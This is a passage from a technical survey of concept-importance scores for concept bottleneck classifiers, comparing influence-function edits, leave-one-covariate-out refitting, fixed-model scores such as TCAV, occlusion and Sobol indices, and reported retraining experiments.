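The Hessian here is computed from the new loss, which excludes the removed concept, so this is a Newton step. There is no factor $1/n$ because the losses are sums, not averages.

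The formula seems to need the gradients of all 111 remaining concepts. At the optimum, however, the gradients of all 112 add up to zero, so the remaining concepts' gradient equals minus the removed concept's gradient:

$$\nabla L_{-r}(\hat\theta) = -\nabla L_r(\hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta_{-r} \approx \hat\theta + \left[\nabla^2 L_{-r}(\hat\theta)\right]^{-1}\nabla L_r(\hat\theta).$$

This has the same form as the Newton step for removing an example, with a column of the grid in place of a row.

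The estimate can use either the removed concept's gradient or the remaining concepts' gradient. The two versions differ if training stopped early, because the gradients then do not cancel. The version with the remaining concepts' gradient also includes the step that further training would have taken, so it would change the model even if no concept were removed. The version with the removed concept's gradient doesn't have this fault, so it is safer for measuring importance.

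At the optimum, the gradient of $L_r$ is zero throughout the last layer, because each row of that layer affects only its own concept's error. The gradient can be nonzero only in the earlier layers, which all the concepts share, so any change to the other concepts' predictions starts there. If the earlier layers are frozen, removing "striped" leaves the predictions for every other concept unchanged. When the shared layers change, the other rows of the last layer adjust through the Hessian entries that link the layers. EK-FAC ignores those entries, so in this idealised case it would leave the other rows unchanged.

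The loss $L_{-r}$ does not depend on the unused row for "striped", so the curvature in those directions is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Damping makes the Hessian invertible but leaves the row at its old value, because the gradient there is also zero. Someone implementing the formula therefore has to set the row to zero separately, as the restriction in Hu and colleagues' derivation requires. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights, and both the gradient and the Hessian include that penalty, the Newton step sets the row to exactly zero by itself.

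### Updating the label predictor

For the label predictor, Hu and colleagues set the removed concept to zero in every photograph instead of deleting it. The two are equivalent when the label predictor is linear. The score for class $k$ is $b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\hat c_j$, so if $\hat c_r$ is always zero, the term $w_{kr}\hat c_r$ is zero for any $w_{kr}$. Any choice of the other weights then gives the same class scores, and so the same training loss, as in a model that never had the concept. The two models therefore have the same best values for these weights and make the same predictions. This is their Lemma 4.5, so one can delete $w_{kr}$ after the update.

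If the label predictor has an unpenalized constant $b_k$ for each class, the value chosen to represent "off" does not matter once the predictor has been refitted to it. For example, if "striped" were set to 3 in every photograph, the term $3w_{kr}$ would be the same for all of them, and refitting could merge it with $b_k$. The choice does change a score computed with the model held fixed.

Write $\bar c_i$ for the edited concept predictor's outputs on photograph $i$, with concept $r$ set to zero, $w$ for all the weights and constants of the label predictor, and $\ell$ for its loss on one photograph. The original parameters $\hat w$ were optimal for the old concept values, but usually not for the new ones, so the gradient of the new loss at $\hat w$ is not zero. Theorem 4.6 takes a Newton step from there:

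$$\hat w_{-r} \approx \hat w - \left[\sum_i \nabla^2 \ell(\hat w;\, \bar c_i, y_i)\right]^{-1}\sum_i \nabla \ell(\hat w;\, \bar c_i, y_i).$$

One can also skip this approximation and retrain the label predictor directly, since it is a single layer. Hu and colleagues say this is more practical and more accurate. Only the edit to the concept predictor is then an estimate.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, restate both theorems unchanged and add an estimate for new training examples.

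### Old curvature or new

As stated, both theorems use the Hessian of the new loss. Hu and colleagues' proofs and pseudocode do not always do so.

| Version in Hu and colleagues | Curvature used for the concept predictor | Curvature used for the label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems as stated | New loss | New loss |
| Pseudocode with full Hessians | New loss | Original loss |
| Pseudocode with EK-FAC | Original loss | Original loss |

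The original curvature takes less computation, because one inverse serves for all 112 concepts. How much accuracy it costs is easy to work out for a linear predictor with a squared loss, if the concept values have mean zero and the edit leaves the other concepts' values unchanged. Let $A$ be the covariance matrix of the remaining concepts and $b$ the vector of their covariances with the removed concept. When the removed concept had weight $\hat w_r$, refitting changes the other weights by

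$$A^{-1}b\,\hat w_r.$$

The Newton step gives exactly this answer, since the loss is quadratic. With the original Hessian, the estimated change is

$$\frac{A^{-1}b\,\hat w_r}{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the removed concept's variance that the remaining concepts can predict linearly.

Using the original curvature therefore overstates how much the other concepts compensate for the missing one. If they predict half of its variance, the estimated change in their weights is twice the true change, and if they predict 90%, it is ten times the true change. Multiplying the estimate by $1 - R^2$ corrects this. In linear regression, the influence estimate for an example is instead too small, at $1 - h$ times the true value.

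The exaggeration can reverse the sign of a concept's importance. If two concepts have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and both have the value 1 on some input, removing one should lower the score by 0.1 times its weight. The estimate with the original curvature instead gives an increase of 3.7 times the weight. Damping shrinks the error, and the factor is only approximate for a classification loss. Still, CUB's concepts are options in multiple-choice questions, so a removed concept can often be predicted well from the others.

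Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for the concept predictor. It assumes a convex loss, which their concept predictor, a network based on ResNet-18, does not have. The proof adds two errors together: the distance from the retrained model to the Newton step, and the distance from the Newton step to an estimate that uses the original Hessian. For one concept, the second part is

$$C\left(\frac{1}{\delta+\sigma'} + \frac{1}{\delta+\sigma}\right),$$

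where $C$ is an upper limit on the size of a concept's gradient, $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the smallest curvatures of the original and new losses. Under the same assumptions, leaving the concept predictor completely unedited gives an error of at most $C/(\delta+\sigma')$, which is smaller. The bound therefore cannot show that the edit improves on doing nothing. The weakness comes from adding the two inverse Hessians where the algebra calls for subtracting them. For the Newton step in the theorem the second part disappears, and the part that remains grows with the square of the number of removed concepts.

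### A score for one photograph

The two updates produce an estimate of the whole retrained classifier, which one can run on any input. The importance of concept $r$ for class $k$ on photograph $x$ is the class score from the original model minus the class score from the edited one:

$$I_{kr}(x) = s_k(x;\, \hat\theta, \hat w) - s_k(x;\, \hat\theta_{-r}, \hat w_{-r}).$$

This estimates the refitted score. Hu and colleagues rank concepts for the model as a whole, but their theorems and one subtraction are enough to compute the score for a single input.

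With a linear label predictor, the score splits exactly into three parts. A hat marks a value in the original model and a bar marks a value in the edited one:

$$I_{kr}(x) = \hat w_{kr}\hat c_r \;+\; \sum_{j\neq r}\hat w_{kj}(\hat c_j - \bar c_j) \;+\; \Big[(\hat b_k - \bar b_k) + \sum_{j\neq r}(\hat w_{kj}-\bar w_{kj})\,\bar c_j\Big].$$

The term $\hat w_{kr}\hat c_r$ is the fixed-model score, with zero as the "off" value. The sum over $\hat c_j - \bar c_j$ is the effect of the concept predictor's changed outputs for the other concepts. The bracket is the effect of the label predictor's new weights and constants. If other concepts can replace "striped", the bracket tends to be negative for a zebra and cancels part of the fixed-model score. Reporting the parts separately can show whether a low refitted score means that the model didn't use the concept or that it could have predicted the label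 without it.

Adding a constant to every class score in a classifier does not change the probabilities, so two training runs can give identical predictions but different raw scores. Comparing the raw scores of the original and retrained models could then suggest an effect where there is none. Subtracting the average score over all classes from each model's scores before comparing them removes this ambiguity.

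### Removing features from training data

Hu and colleagues' treatment of the label predictor has a precursor in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove information from a trained model without retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove private details that appear in many training examples. One of their test cases was a spam filter whose input features included people's names. Deleting every email that contains a name would discard much useful data, so they removed only the name features.

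Their method finds the examples $z_i$ in which the feature is not zero and makes a copy $\tilde z_i$ of each with the feature set to zero. It then estimates the effect of replacing the originals with the copies:

$$\Delta\theta = -H^{-1}\left[\sum_i \nabla\ell(\tilde z_i, \hat\theta) - \sum_i \nabla\ell(z_i, \hat\theta)\right].$$

This is Koh and Liang's estimate for an altered example, summed over all the affected examples. The method then deletes the input that has become useless. A lemma like the one for the label predictor justifies this deletion and holds for any model that begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, including many neural networks. One update is enough because the inputs here are fixed data. Hu and colleagues needed two because a bottleneck model learns its concept values.

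It is also unclear which Hessian Warnecke and colleagues use. They derive their formula with the Hessian of the original loss, which makes it an influence estimate. For a linear regression, this estimate would exaggerate the change in the other weights by the same factor, $1/(1-R^2)$. But their pseudocode draws the examples for the Hessian from the corrected data, so it approximates a Newton step.

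The error guarantee applies to strictly convex losses with a penalty on the weights, such as penalised logistic regression. It bounds the size of the gradient that remains after the update, where a gradient of zero would mean that the edited model is identical to the retrained one. The bound grows with the square of the number of affected examples and with the square of the size of the changes. The proof also requires the Hessian to be computed on the corrected data, because it relies on the two Hessians in the calculation differing only in their parameters. Using the Hessian of the original data would add a further error that grows roughly with the square of the size of the edit.

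This dependence on the number of affected examples matters for concepts because a concept predictor gives nearly every photograph some value for "striped", whereas a name may occur in only a few dozen emails. Warnecke and colleagues say that their method works for changes to hundreds of features and thousands of labels, but not to millions of data points. They also split one large edit into ten smaller ones and recalculated the Hessian each time, which reduced the remaining gradient, considerably on some datasets, but took ten times as long.

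### The statistical target: leave-one-covariate-out

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) inference is the standard statistical name for measuring the effect of refitting a model without one of its inputs, or covariates. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed the method, which fits a model on part of the data, refits it on the same data without covariate $r$, and compares the two models' errors on new cases. The covariate's importance is the increase in prediction error when it is left out. The method treats the model as a black box and does not assume that the model is correct.

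*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes the quantity for any loss, including a classification loss:

$$\psi_r = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(\mu_{-r}(X_{-r}), Y\big) - \ell\big(\mu(X), Y\big)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the full model, $\mu_{-r}$ is the model refitted without covariate $r$, and the average runs over new cases $X$ with their true answers $Y$. If the covariates are the concept values and the expectation covers a test set, $\psi_r$ measures how much the classifier's loss increases when it never learns the concept.

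LOCO and the refitted score compare the same kinds of models, but LOCO measures whether the predictions get worse, which requires the true label. The refitted score measures how much a class score changes, whether or not the change improves the prediction. For example, if a classifier labels a horse behind a striped fence as "zebra", the concept "striped" may have a large positive refitted score for "zebra" but a negative LOCO value, since the prediction would improve without the concept.

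Covariates that carry the same information can all get low LOCO values. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that LOCO measures what each variable adds to all the others, so it misses how useful such covariates are as a group. Each option for a bird's back pattern could have an importance near zero, even if back patterns matter a lot for predicting the species. Hu and colleagues' theorems offer a partial remedy because they also apply to sets of concepts. An analyst can remove all the back-pattern options in one edit and measure their combined importance.

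### A cheap approximation for neural networks

LOCO needs a new training run for every variable. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, replaced each run with a linear regression. Their method, LazyVI, sets variable $r$ to its mean in every training example and passes the altered examples $x_i^{(r)}$ through the trained network $h_{\hat\theta}$. It then looks for the change in the parameters that best corrects the resulting errors, treating the network as linear in its parameters:

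$$\Delta\theta = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[e_i - \omega^\top\phi_i\right]^2 + \lambda\|\omega\|^2.$$

Here $e_i = y_i - h_{\hat\theta}(x_i^{(r)})$ is the error on an altered example, and $\phi_i$ is the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to its parameters. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the parameter change $\Delta\theta$ small. The variable's importance is the squared error of the network with parameters $\hat\theta + \Delta\theta$ and the variable set to its mean, minus the squared error of the original network.

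The solution shows how LazyVI relates to the other methods. If the rows of the matrix $\Phi$ are the gradients $\phi_i$ and $e$ is the list of errors, then

$$\Delta\theta = \left(\tfrac{1}{n}\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\tfrac{1}{n}\Phi^\top e.$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi/n$ is the Gauss–Newton approximation to the curvature of the squared loss, up to a constant factor. It uses only first derivatives of the network, and $\lambda$ acts as damping. Because LazyVI calculates the gradients on the altered data, it uses the curvature of the new loss and avoids the exaggeration that comes from the original Hessian. But LazyVI shares a weakness with Theorem 4.4. The errors $e_i$ include whatever the original network had not yet learned, so if its training stopped early, part of the update is further training.

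Gao and colleagues prove that the error of the importance estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof requires a sufficiently large penalty and a network whose gradients can represent the gap between the original and retrained models. They also derive confidence intervals, which Hu and colleagues' method lacks.

Their paper also compares refitting with what they call dropout, which puts the variable's mean into the unchanged network. If the true relationship is linear, the variable has coefficient $\beta_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$, and the other variables predict a share $R^2$ of that variance, then

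$$\psi_r^{\text{dropout}} = \beta_r^2\sigma_r^2, \qquad \psi_r^{\text{refitted}} = \beta_r^2\sigma_r^2\,(1 - R^2).$$

Dropout therefore overstates the loss from never having the variable, again by the factor $1/(1-R^2)$. The two measures agree only when the removed variable is uncorrelated with all the others or has no effect.

The original LazyVI covers squared error, not classification. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) extends it to two-class problems and reports importance scores close to those from retraining. Its main practical limit is memory, because the calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. A million examples would need a trillion entries. Neither version treats a variable as something an earlier stage of the network had to learn, so in a bottleneck model LazyVI could replace the edit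 to the label predictor but not the edit to the concept predictor.

### A concept influence that reduces to the gradient

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, propose a different formula for bottleneck models that classify restaurant reviews. The concepts are properties such as the quality of the food or the service. For a review $z$ with label $t$, the influence of concept value $v_j$ on the prediction $\hat t$ is

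$$I(v_j) = \frac{\partial \hat t}{\partial v_j}\;\cdot\;\nabla L(z,t)^\top\, Q^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,t),$$

where $L$ is the loss, its gradient is with respect to the model's parameters, and $Q$ is the Hessian of the training loss.

Only the factor $\partial\hat t/\partial v_j$ depends on the concept. The remaining factor, $q(z,t)$, is the same for every concept in the review. If $Q$ has only positive curvature, $q$ is positive unless the gradient of the loss is zero, in which case every concept scores zero. Multiplying by a positive $q$ does not change the order of the scores, so within one input the formula ranks concepts exactly as the plain gradient does, and the inverse Hessian does not affect the ranking. If $Q$ has some negative curvature, as it can in a neural network without enough damping, $q$ can be negative, which reverses the ranking.

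The factor $q$ resembles an ordinary influence score in which the training example and the test example are the same review. It tends to be large when the model fits the review badly. It may help find unusual reviews, but it does not indicate which concept mattered.

The label predictor in *CLIF* is linear, with scores $\hat y = W_2c + b_2$, so the derivative of a class score with respect to a concept is the weight that connects them, which is the same for every input. For a given class, the concepts therefore have the same order for every review, whether or not the review mentions them. In an animal classifier of this kind, "striped" would have the same rank for "zebra" on a photograph of a zebra as on one of a plain brown horse. Averaging over many inputs doesn't help, because the average for a class is the weight multiplied by the average of $q$. With the derivative of a probability instead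 of a class score, the order could vary between inputs, but it would still be the order of the plain gradients.

Even the simplest fixed-model score, $w_{kj}\hat c_j$, uses more information about the input, since it includes the concept's value. The formula of Sun and colleagues also has no term for how the other parameters would adapt if the model had never learned the concept. An influence function for that question needs the concept's own training errors inside the product with the inverse Hessian. For the concept predictor, the effect of removing concept $r$ on a class score $s$ is, to first order,

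$$\nabla s(\hat\theta)^\top\left[\sum_j\nabla^2 L_j(\hat\theta)\right]^{-1}\nabla L_r(\hat\theta),$$

before any change in the label predictor. In this expression the inverse Hessian multiplies a different gradient for each concept, so it can change their order.

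## Scores with and without refitting, compared on a worked example

The plain gradient, which determines how the formula in *CLIF* ranks concepts, is one of several fixed-model scores. These scores measure how a trained classifier responds when a concept's value changes and the weights stay the same.

### The main fixed-model scores

Kim and colleagues use the directional derivative. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer, $s_k$ the score for class $k$ as a function of those activations, and $v$ a concept direction of length 1. Then

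$$S_k(x) = \nabla s_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along the concept direction. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports the share of a class's photographs for which this rate is positive. Any set of images yields some direction, even a random one, so they retrain the probe many times, typically 500, against different random images. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

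Setting a concept to zero is also called occlusion, after an older technique that moves a blank patch across an image to find the regions that matter to the prediction.

Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), used a score based on variance. They first express each activation vector as a sum of concept directions with non-negative coefficients $u_i$. They then multiply each coefficient by its own random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, which dims every concept by a different amount, and run the result through the rest of the network many times. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

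$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid \text{all } M_j \text{ with } j \neq i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every random number except $M_i$ is held fixed, so it includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. Fel, Picard and their co-authors preferred this index to the directional derivative because neural network gradients are noisy, especially at layers far from the output. In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score. The Sobol index is still in use, for example in *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025).

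Some of this literature uses "influence" in a different sense. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) define the influence of an internal unit $z_j$ in a trained network as the average of $\partial s/\partial z_j$ over a chosen set of inputs. This measure involves no training examples, no Hessian and no refitting, so it is not an influence function. It can still identify important units. When Leino and colleagues kept only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on the class "chainsaw", the share of chainsaw photographs that the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%, without any false alarms.

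### One family of scores

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) shows that these scores are all attribution methods applied to concepts instead of pixels. An attribution method divides a prediction among a model's inputs. Rebuilding the activations from the concept values $u$ makes the rest of the network a function of $u$, so any attribution method can be applied to it. TCAV corresponds to the gradient and CRAFT to the Sobol index. Seven other methods, including occlusion, can be applied to concepts in the same way.

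The differences mostly disappear at the penultimate layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations and therefore of the concept values. Let $w_i$ be the resulting weight of concept $i$. The gradient is $w_i$ for every image. Occlusion gives $w_iu_i$, as does the gradient multiplied by the concept's value. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from zero to the actual value, also gives $w_iu_i$. (The paper's appendix has half this amount, apparently by a slip, but the ranking is the same.) The Sobol index is not in their list of closed forms, but it is easy to work out:

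$$T_i = \frac{(w_iu_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_ju_j)^2}.$$

It ranks concepts by the size of their occlusion scores and discards the sign.

Fel and colleagues then proved that occlusion, integrated gradients and two related methods are optimal at this layer on three standard tests. Two of the tests remove or add concepts one at a time in order of importance and record how fast the class score changes. The third removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drops in class score with the sums of the concepts' importance scores. All three tests set concepts to zero in the trained network, as occlusion does. The theorems therefore show that these methods predict how a fixed model will respond, but they do not show which concepts a retrained model could do without.

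### Two correlated concepts

An example with made-up numbers shows how far the two kinds of score can differ. Suppose a linear label predictor computes a zebra score from two concepts, "stripes" ($c_1$) and "hooves" ($c_2$). In the training data both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above average. Their correlation is 0.9. Training minimised the squared error and gave

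$$s = 1\cdot c_1 + 0.5\cdot c_2.$$

To keep the example simple, removing a concept changes only the label predictor, and the other concept's values stay as they were.

A photograph with values $(2, 2)$ has a class score of 3. Switching stripes off lowers the class score to 1, so the fixed-model score is 2.

If we remove stripes and refit the model with hooves as the only input, the best weight for hooves is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, which is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$. The weight increases by 0.9 because hooves predicts most of what stripes contributed. The refitted model gives the photograph a score of 2.8, so the refitted score for stripes is only 0.2.

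For any weights and any input, the same calculation gives

$$I_1 = (w_1c_1 + w_2c_2) - (w_2 + 0.9\,w_1)\,c_2 = w_1(c_1 - 0.9\,c_2).$$

Here $0.9\,c_2$ is the best linear prediction of stripes from hooves, so the refitted score is the weight of stripes times the part of stripes that hooves does not predict. The fixed-model score is the same weight times the whole value of stripes.

| Values of (stripes, hooves) | Class score | Score with stripes off | Score after refitting without stripes | Fixed-model score | Refitted score |
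|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (2, −1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

The second input could be a tiger with clear stripes and no hooves. Stripes has the same fixed-model score as before, but its refitted score is larger because a model that used only hooves would score this animal as if it had few stripes. This combination would be very rare with a correlation of 0.9. The third input could be a plain horse. Its stripes value is already "off", so the fixed-model score is 0. But most animals with hooves in this dataset have stripes, so the absence of stripes is evidence against "zebra". A model without the stripes concept could not use that evidence and would give the horse a higher zebra score.

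The other fixed-model scores also ignore the correlation. The gradient is 1 for stripes and 0.5 for hooves on every input, so TCAV would give both its maximum score. The Sobol indices for $(2, 2)$ are 0.8 and 0.2, and they don't depend on how the concepts vary together in real photographs because CRAFT draws a separate random number for each concept.

Correlation between concepts can still affect a fixed-model score by changing the estimated concept direction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, imagine a classifier that uses only an animal's colour, and a dataset in which 90% of cats are white and 90% of dogs are black. A probe for "cat" may then find nearly the same direction as a probe for colour, and TCAV would score "cat" as important. The same can happen with stripes and hooves. Suppose we find the hooves direction by averaging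 photographs with high hooves values. Those photographs also have high stripes values, so the direction is proportional to $(0.9, 1)$. In a model that ignored hooves, the derivative along this direction would still be 90% of the derivative along the corresponding direction for stripes.

### How correlation changes average importance

Averaged over the training data, the squared fixed-model score for stripes is 1 and the squared refitted score is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is the factor $1 - R^2$ that Gao and colleagues derived for dropout and refitting. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports the same pattern for several kinds of model. As two features became more correlated, their importance fell under measures that refit the model or draw new values consistent with the other features, but not when the analyst shuffled a feature's values among the examples and reused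 the old model.

Shuffling a feature and switching it off both produce inputs that may be unlike any in the model's training data. Switching off stripes in the first photograph gives $(0, 2)$. If the concepts are normally distributed, a stripes value of 0 is more than four standard deviations below the value predicted from a hooves value of 2. This makes no difference in a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, but a deep network's output on such an input may have little to do with how it handles real photographs.

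Even in a linear model, a fixed-model score can be large when the model has learned nothing useful. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model $x_1 - x_2$ whose two inputs are always identical and unrelated to the target. Its output is always 0. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match between the inputs and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so $x_1$ appears important. Removing $x_1$ and refitting gives a score of 0, because the best model still outputs 0.

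### Estimating the refitted score

A Newton step with the Hessian of the new loss gives the refitted score exactly in this example, because the squared error of a linear model is quadratic. After the edit, stripes is zero in every photograph. At the old weights, the gradient of the new loss with respect to the hooves weight is $-0.9$, because the model now underestimates the target whenever hooves is high. The curvature is the variance of hooves, which is 1. The step is therefore

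$$w_2 = 0.5 + \frac{0.9}{1} = 1.4.$$

The plain influence formula uses the Hessian of the old loss:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new loss has the same gradient as before, $0$ for the stripes weight and $-0.9$ for the hooves weight. The formula raises the hooves weight by $0.9/0.19 = 4.74$, to 5.24. For the input $(2, 2)$, the estimated class score is about 10.5, so the estimated importance of stripes is $3 - 10.5 = -7.5$. The correct value is $0.2$, so the estimate has the wrong sign and its magnitude is far too large.

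The error arises because the old Hessian was computed with stripes included, when the stripes weight could compensate for a change in the hooves weight. If one rises and the other falls, the predictions barely change, so the effective curvature for hooves is only 0.19 when the stripes weight is free to adjust. Removing stripes removes this compensation and raises the curvature to 1.

One can also see the error by removing the concept gradually. If stripes is set to zero in a random share $\varepsilon$ of the photographs and the model is refitted each time, the hooves weight is

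$$w_2(\varepsilon) = \frac{0.095 + 1.305\,\varepsilon}{0.19 + 0.81\,\varepsilon}.$$

It rises from 0.5 to 1.4, but more than a third of the increase comes from the first tenth of the photographs. The slope falls from 4.74 to 0.17. The influence formula uses the initial slope throughout, so it overestimates the increase.

Gradually scaling the stripes values down to zero by the same factor in every photograph leads to a different error. A refitted model would raise the weight of stripes to make up for the smaller values, so its predictions would not change until the values reached zero. Extrapolating from the start of that path leaves the hooves weight at 0.5 and gives an importance of 2, which is the fixed-model score. A linear extrapolation for a concept therefore depends on the path used to remove it, even though both paths end with the same data.

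Damping reduces the overshoot, but adding 0.01 to the diagonal of $H$, the value that Koh and Liang used for a convolutional network, still gives an importance of about $-7$ for stripes. The sign becomes correct only when the damping exceeds about 0.46, nearly half the variance of a concept. For a single linear layer, computing the new Hessian or refitting the layer directly avoids the problem.

### Credit that two concepts share

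The two fixed-model scores for $(2, 2)$, 2 for stripes and 1 for hooves, add up to the class score of 3 because the model is linear and both means are zero. If the class score were the product $c_1c_2$, it would be 4 for this input, and switching off either concept would remove all 4.

The refitted scores are 0.2 for stripes and 0.1 for hooves, a total of 0.3. After both concepts are removed, the refitted model can only predict the average of 0, so the refitted score of the pair is 3. The difference of 2.7 between the pair's score and the total is credit the concepts share, since either can replace the other. On the input $(2, -1)$, the refitted scores are 2.9 and $-1.4$, and their sum equals the class score of 1.5 only by coincidence.

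Refitting with one concept alone gives a very different result. *xplainfi* (2026) calls this leave-one-covariate-in and compares a model fitted to a single feature with one that has no features. In the example, the $(2, 2)$ photograph scores 2.9 in a model with only stripes and 2.8 in a model with only hooves. Each concept looks nearly sufficient by itself, even though it looks nearly unnecessary when the other is present.

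A Shapley value, from game theory, combines these results by averaging a concept's contribution over every order in which one could add the concepts to the model. Stripes contributes 2.9 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes last, for an average of 1.55. Hooves averages 1.45. The two values add up to 3, with the shared credit divided equally between them.

Shapley values can also be computed with the model held fixed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) compares two ways of doing this in linear models. The interventional version ignores correlations and scores each feature as its weight times its distance from the mean, which gives 2 and 1 in the example. The observational version fills in each missing feature with its expected value given the known ones. If the concepts are normally distributed, it gives 1.55 and 1.45, the same as refitting.

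The scores agree because, under squared error, the best model without stripes always predicts the average of the full model's score among photographs with the same hooves value. For leave-one-covariate-out, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires both fitted models to approach the best possible predictors. A poorly trained classifier may not meet this condition.

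ConceptSHAP, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, adapts Shapley values to concepts and refits only part of the model. For each subset of concepts, it trains a mapping from the concept values back to the network's activations, keeps the later layers fixed, and measures the resulting accuracy. The computation grows quickly with the number of concepts, since ten concepts have 1,024 subsets.

### Which score to use

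An analyst can use the directional derivative to check whether a class score responds to a concept at all. It suits a first check on a concept that should have no effect, such as gender in an occupation classifier. TCAV, which uses this derivative, needs neither retraining nor concept labels in the training data. However, the derivative measures the effect of a small change, so it reveals little about how much of a particular score depends on the concept.

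Occlusion is the better choice for explaining or correcting a decision by an existing model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending company, ranked each applicant's features by the two kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their mean values in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, since that ranking starts with the feature whose change has the greatest effect. Occlusion scores can also show which concepts lead to errors. Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the lemon photographs they studied, and that the same texture led the network to mistake an orange for a lemon.

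Sobol indices are useful for ranking concepts at earlier layers, where concepts interact and gradients are noisy. They have no sign, so an analyst must also look at the occlusion score to tell whether a concept supports or opposes a class.

The refitted score applies to decisions about what a future classifier should learn. Someone building a bottleneck model may want to know whether annotating stripes is worth the expense. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether measuring one biomarker is necessary when the others are available. A refitted score near zero would suggest that it is not. The score also helps check whether deleting a sensitive concept removes its effect. If the predictions barely change after refitting without it, the other concepts probably carry the same information, and the effect remains.

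A low refitted score doesn't show that a concept is irrelevant to the class. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover those genes from a fitted linear model. They recovered more of them with observational Shapley values, which spread credit among correlated genes, than with interventional values. Refitting without one gene at a time would miss both genes in any pair of near-copies, even if both affected the response.

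## Experiments that remove concepts and retrain the classifier

The direct way to test an estimated refitted score is to remove the concept, retrain the classifier and compare the estimate with the actual score. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced such a test for pixels, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the pixels in every image that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The tester also needs a random ranking for comparison, because removing any large set of inputs can lower a model's accuracy. Each ranking needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data produce slightly different models.

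### Edited and retrained models compared

Hu and colleagues tested their method on CUB, on 36,369 knee X-rays from a study of osteoarthritis, and on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The X-ray dataset has ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space. Each CelebA photograph has 40 yes-or-no attributes, and they used 8 as classes and the other 32 as concepts. In the 2026 extension, Lin and colleagues added Derm7pt, which has 1,011 images of skin lesions. Its concepts are seven features that dermatologists look for, and the classifier predicts whether the lesion is a melanoma.

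Both teams removed concepts at random, taking one concept from the X-ray model and ten from the CUB model, and repeated this with five random seeds. They do not say how many concepts they removed for CelebA or Derm7pt. They then compared a model retrained from scratch with two edited models, one using the plain Hessian and the other EK-FAC. The figures for skin lesions come from Lin and colleagues, and the rest come from Hu and colleagues.

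| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, plain Hessian | F1, EK-FAC | Minutes to retrain | Minutes to edit with EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 0.8448 | 0.8214 | 0.8403 | 259 | 2.4 |
| CUB | 0.7811 | 0.7579 | 0.7787 | 87 | 0.6 |
| CelebA | 0.3776 | 0.3609 | 0.3761 | 356 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions | 0.7697 | 0.7421 | 0.7609 | 36 | 0.3 |

The EK-FAC edit was between 110 and 150 times faster than retraining. At these speeds, removing each of CUB's 112 concepts in turn would take almost a week by retraining and a little over an hour by editing.

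The EK-FAC edit also came close to the F1 of retraining, with a gap of 0.0024 on CUB. The largest gap, 0.0088, was on skin lesions. That dataset has only seven concepts, so removing even one is a proportionally larger edit than removing ten of 112, and a larger error is not surprising. Lin and colleagues also report results for the three older datasets, but their F1 scores and run times for retraining are identical to those in the earlier paper, so those rows are not an independent replication.

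It is harder to tell whether the edit helped, because neither team reports the original model's F1 with these results. Lin and colleagues give a starting F1 of about 0.780 for a later experiment on CUB. If that figure also applies here, removing ten random concepts and retraining did not lower F1, and the unedited model would have matched the retrained F1 as closely as the EK-FAC edit did. The plain Hessian edit, at 0.7579, would have been worse than no edit.

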